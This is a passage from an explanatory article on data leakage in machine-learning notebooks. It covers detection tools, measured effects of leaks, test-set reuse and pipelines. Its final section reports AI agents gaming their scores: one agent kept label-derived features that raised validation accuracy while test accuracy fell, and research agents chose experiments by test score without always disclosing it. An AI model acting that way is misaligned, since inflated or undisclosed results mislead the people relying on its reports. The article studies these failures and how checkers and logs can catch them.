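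Each of the 25 correct warnings applies to one order of running a notebook's cells, so one notebook can produce several. Ten warnings, from 5 notebooks, concerned mixing steps, and 15, from 11 notebooks, concerned overlapping rows. The paper's rate of 1.2% is the 25 warnings divided by the number of notebooks. At most 16 notebooks had leakage, which is under 0.8%.

One of the overlaps is an off-by-one error, here reduced to the two lines that matter:

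```python
X_train = X.iloc[:split+1]
X_test = X.iloc[split:end]
```

The row at position `split` ends up in both tables. This is the kind of overlapping split that Yang and colleagues judged too rare to look for. The 11 notebooks with overlap include other errors, so the result is consistent with their judgement. Some of the overlaps occur only if the user skips the cell that splits the data, and Yang's tool wouldn't report those because it reads a notebook from top to bottom.

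Urban and colleagues don't check for multi-test leakage, which helps explain why their rate is far below the 29.6% that Yang and colleagues found on GitHub. It can't explain the difference on Kaggle, where Yang and colleagues counted only preprocessing leakage and still found it in more than 55% of notebooks, compared with 5 out of 2,111 in Urban and colleagues' study.

That difference is probably due in part to the program's limit of five cells per chain. The notebooks had 24 cells on average. A chain can skip irrelevant cells, such as plots, but a notebook that loads, cleans, scales, splits, trains and scores in separate cells needs six. The reported leaks ran through one to five cells, so some reached the limit. Subotić and colleagues had run the earlier version without a limit but didn't report how many leaks it found, so their results don't show how many the limit causes the program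 to miss.

The choice of notebooks matters too. Yang and colleagues picked competitions in which they expected leakage, whereas Urban and colleagues reused a collection from earlier research and don't name its four competitions. The two programs also classify functions differently. NBLyzer uses a simple list of common pandas and scikit-learn functions, so it may miss some mixing steps. But unlike Yang's tool, it counts every use of `fillna`, which fills in missing values, as a mixing step. That should produce more warnings.

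The habit of joining the training and test tables doesn't explain the low number either. Scaling the joined table and then splitting it again should trigger a warning under the rules Urban and colleagues published. Either few of their notebooks did this, or the program missed many that did. Urban and colleagues had people check only the warnings, so their paper does not report recall.

Running both tools on the same notebooks would help settle the question. Yang and colleagues couldn't do this in 2022 because the NBLyzer leakage analysis wasn't public. NBLyzer has since become available on GitHub, but the 2025 paper compares the new analysis only with NBLyzer's older one and doesn't cite Yang and colleagues.

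## Which warnings to act on and how to keep test data out of training

A warning can correctly identify a leak that makes no practical difference. When Yang and colleagues experimented with leaky notebooks from their collection, accuracy often changed little or not at all, though they couldn't test this systematically because public notebooks are so hard to run. They expect some data scientists to dismiss certain warnings, such as one about a median computed over a whole column. Some tutorials mention their leak and leave it in "for the sake of simplicity". But the researchers also heard privately of teams at large technology companies that had accidentally tested models on training data and got entirely misleading results.

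They answer the objection by arguing that preprocessing leakage is a bad coding pattern even where it does no harm, and that teachers in particular should insist on avoiding it. That is a good reason to teach the correct order of steps, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to distrust a score. Two studies from 2026 measured how much different leaks change scores.

### How much leakage changes the score

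*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 public datasets, all tables with a yes-or-no label. The median table had about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. For each leak, the study compared the scores of a correct and a leaky version of the same workflow, run on the same splits. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) did the same for five leaks on six public and two artificial datasets. It used three types of model and five random splits, for a total of 600 comparisons.

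Both studies use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The table shows how much each leak changed AUC on average, in points (hundredths of AUC).

| Leak | Kind in Yang's terms | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the whole table | Preprocessing, without labels | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with overall medians | Preprocessing, without labels | – | −0.11 |
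| PCA on the whole table | Preprocessing, without labels | +0.1 | – |
| Selecting columns on the whole table | Preprocessing, with labels | +0.1 to +1.8 | +1.93 |
| Target encoding on the whole table | Preprocessing, with labels | +2.1 | +2.42 |
| Copies of test rows in the training data | Overlap | +1.3 to +2.6 | +1.52 |
| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | Multi-test | +4.0 | – |

Preprocessing leakage had almost no effect unless the transformation used the labels. Target encoding, for example, replaces a category such as a postcode with the average label of its rows. If that average includes the test rows, each test row's own label helps determine one of its features. Each label has more effect on the average when the category has fewer rows. In Sharma's experiments with logistic regression, the gain was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with fifty.

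Sharma's figures for the two label-based leaks come from stress tests. In one, the target-encoded category was random, with about five rows per value. In the other, columns were selected from a table padded with at least 150 columns of noise. Roth found that selecting columns too early added only 0.1 points in typical tables, but 1.8 points in tables with more than one column for every ten rows. The 2022 study's random-data program has fifty columns for every row, so its result is an extreme case.

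The effect of overlap leakage depends on how easily a model memorises individual rows. Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows into the training data, which raised random forests' score by 2.55 points and logistic regression's by 0.65. Roth also reports large gains from oversampling with SMOTE and similar methods, but describes the experiment inconsistently. It would be overlap leakage if the oversampling came before the split, according to the results section, but not if the artificial rows stayed on one side of the split, according to the introduction.

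Overlap warnings are worth acting on first, along with preprocessing warnings about steps that use labels. The tool classifies both `SelectKBest` and a scaler as reduce steps, so the developer has to check which function caused the warning. The most common causes on GitHub, such as scaling and word counts, don't use labels. In those cases, moving the split before the preprocessing is still worth the small effort, but the reported score was probably about right.

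This applies to randomly split tables of independent rows, which the two studies mainly tested. Sharma cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that preprocessing without labels can bias a score in either direction. Yang and colleagues say that leakage particularly affects predictions on data unlike the training data.

### When reusing test data matters

Roth's figure of 4.0 points for multi-test leakage overstates the bias because the leaky workflow chose the best of ten models by test score, while the correct one chose a model at random. The model with the best test score is often a better model, and a developer could get much of the same benefit without leakage by choosing on validation data.

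Roth estimates that luck explains about 90% of the gain at around 2,000 rows and 10% at 10,000. The estimate relies on another experiment, which picks the best of ten runs that differ only in their random seed, so any gain should be luck. But the paper reports that gain as 4.5 points in one experiment and 1.6 points for random forests in another. With the lower figure, luck would explain only about 40% of the 4.0-point gain. The raw results aren't public yet, so the discrepancy is hard to resolve.

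Evidence from heavily reused test sets is more reassuring. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had been using for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept almost the same order and the best ones lost less. This suggests that years of tuning on the old test images did not cause the drop, since the newest models should then have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, the top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the weaker models from 85.6% to 73.1%.

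Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that test-set reuse was unlikely to have caused the drops in scores. But Roth's introduction cites the same drops as evidence that reuse had inflated the old scores.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors could see a public ranking throughout each competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

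Reusing a test set inflates the best score more when the test set is small. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, while a notebook may have only a hundred test rows. An average notebook with a multi-test warning has four or five evaluations. If the models evaluated were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about one standard error too high. For models that are right 80% of the time, that is four percentage points with 100 test rows and 0.4 with 10,000. Correlated errors would again make the bias smaller.

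Some hidden test sets are small and heavily used. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after about 10,000 reported scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

### Who holds the test data

Yang and colleagues recommend deciding before development starts who will hold the test data, because developers can't leak test data into training if they don't have it. They also discuss several arrangements for contracts and competitions.

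| Arrangement | Leakage it prevents | Leakage it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator holds the test data and scores the model once | All three kinds | None of the three | An evaluator who understands the data and can run the model |
| Competitors get test rows without labels | Overlap | Preprocessing, and multi-test if they get scores back | Low, since competitors send only predictions |
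| Organisers limit the number of submissions | Some multi-test | Preprocessing, and multi-test through extra accounts or other teams' scores | Less feedback |
| Organisers score submissions on part of the hidden data and use the rest once, at the end | Multi-test in the final ranking | Preprocessing if competitors have the test rows | An advantage for teams that are good at exploiting the interim scores |

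The outside evaluator suits contract work, where a developer may have an incentive to report a high score. The evaluator must know enough about the data to split it properly, for instance by keeping all of a patient's scans together. They must also run the model themselves, because sending test rows to the developer's server would reveal the data. Each score they report to the developer weakens the test data slightly, so they can report a few scores but can't keep doing so.

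The arrangement is hardest to use when the developers collected the data themselves, because the evaluator would then have to collect a new set, which is often too expensive. Yang and colleagues suggest that checking the code for common mistakes may be more practical when the two sides trust each other.

Competition organisers could also run every submission once on data that nobody has seen. But they would have to execute untrusted code, support many types of model and pay for the computation, and competitors would get no feedback during the competition. Most organisers compromise. Kaggle, for example, commonly releases the test rows without labels and splits the hidden labels into a public and a private part.

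As *The Ladder* (2015) points out, this protects the final ranking but leaves the public one open to overfitting. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth in the final one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to the team's semi-automatic tuning against the public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots other competitions with large gaps between public and private scores.

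Preprocessing leakage is common on Kaggle, but it probably changes most scores very little. The test labels are withheld, so competitors who process the training and test tables together cannot leak them. The practice could still decide a close ranking, and it becomes riskier if someone copies the code into a project where the test labels are available.

### Pipelines

A developer who holds all the data can prevent preprocessing leakage with a pipeline, which scikit-learn recommends. Calling `fit` on a pipeline fits each preprocessing step and then the model, using only the rows it receives. When the pipeline makes predictions, it applies the fitted steps without changing them. In cross-validation, it repeats the whole process for each split. This only works for steps inside the pipeline:

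```python
# Correct: each split selects columns from its own training rows
model = make_pipeline(SelectKBest(k=10), StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression())
cross_val_score(model, X, y)

# Leaky: the selection has already used every label
X_best = SelectKBest(k=10).fit_transform(X, y)
model = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression())
cross_val_score(model, X_best, y)
```

Yang and colleagues found pipelines in only 5.5% of the GitHub notebooks. Of those, 18.1% still had a preprocessing warning, compared with 12.3% of all notebooks. In the sample they read, developers often left part of the preprocessing outside the pipeline, as in the second example, and some used pipelines incorrectly. The researchers concluded that teaching people to use pipelines matters as much as providing them.

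Comparing the 18.1% warning rate for notebooks with pipelines to the 12.3% rate for all notebooks makes pipelines look worse than they are, because the 12.3% includes notebooks that train no model and so can't get a warning. Among the 65.3% that do train one, the rate is about 18.8%. If nearly all notebooks with pipelines train a model, their rate is close to average. They may also do more preprocessing than other notebooks, which would give them more opportunities for leakage. The figures therefore show that many notebooks with pipelines still have leakage, but not whether pipelines reduce it.

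### Automatic repairs in code editors

Yang and colleagues released their tool as a command-line program. The LeakageDetector extensions bring it into the code editors PyCharm and Visual Studio Code, where it highlights the leaky line and offers a fix.

For preprocessing leakage, the extensions move the split above the step that caused the warning. If the code has no split, the PyCharm version inserts `SPLIT()` and a note asking the developer to complete it. AlOmar and colleagues call these repairs a skeleton for a true fix and warn that the resulting code may not run. The later version by Truong and colleagues rewrites more of the code and can also pass the problem to an AI assistant such as GitHub Copilot.

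Neither version can supply new test data. To repair multi-test leakage, the newer one inserts a call to `load_test_data()`, a function the developer has to write. If that function loads the old test file again, the analysis can't detect that the rows are the same, so the warning may disappear while the leak remains. AlOmar and colleagues suggest that developers with this warning probably just made naming mistakes, which understates the problem.

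The evidence that the extensions help is limited. Eight people tried the first version and three students tried the second. Most were satisfied, though one was less happy with the first version's repairs. Neither study reports how often the repairs were correct.

### Code written by AI agents

AI agents that write machine-learning code can make the same mistakes. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, built an agent that enters Kaggle competitions by writing a program and repeatedly improving its validation score. They noticed that the language model behind it sometimes wrote leaky code, so they added a checker. Before each program runs, the checker extracts the data-preparation code and uses a language model to look for leakage and correct it.

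In one example, the agent joined the training and test tables and filled missing ages with their combined median. The checker changed the code to use statistics from the training data alone. Judging by the 2026 measurements, that leak would have made little difference.

A more serious case came from the *spaceship-titanic* competition, where the researchers ran the agent without the checker. Its changes raised validation accuracy from 0.8188 to 0.8677, while test accuracy fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343. The agent had built features from the labels, which the test table doesn't contain. This is only one competition, but it shows why leakage is a greater risk with an agent that keeps whatever raises its validation score, because such an agent tends to keep leaks too.

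Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To check whether the systems trained on test data, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the true pattern perfectly would score 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest it had used the test labels.

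The researchers found no such peeking. Six of the 40 runs exceeded the limit, some scoring 100%, but in those runs the systems had tested on part of the data or on data they had generated themselves. The papers the systems wrote didn't always disclose this.

Both systems used test scores to choose which experiments to pursue and report, which amounts to multi-test leakage. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, compared with none before the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. With the 10,000 test rows used here, choosing the best of five similar models would inflate the winner's score by chance by less than half a percentage point. The inflation could be much larger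 for an agent that ran hundreds of experiments on a small test set.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect these problems afterwards. Given only the finished paper, the model judged whether a project had data leakage with 45.5% accuracy, no better than guessing. With the code and logs as well, accuracy rose to 80.0%, although the researchers had planted the leaks themselves. The same additions raised its accuracy at detecting whether results had been chosen by test score from 53.5% to 70.0%. Logs are especially useful for detecting this practice because they can record evaluations that no longer appear in the final code.
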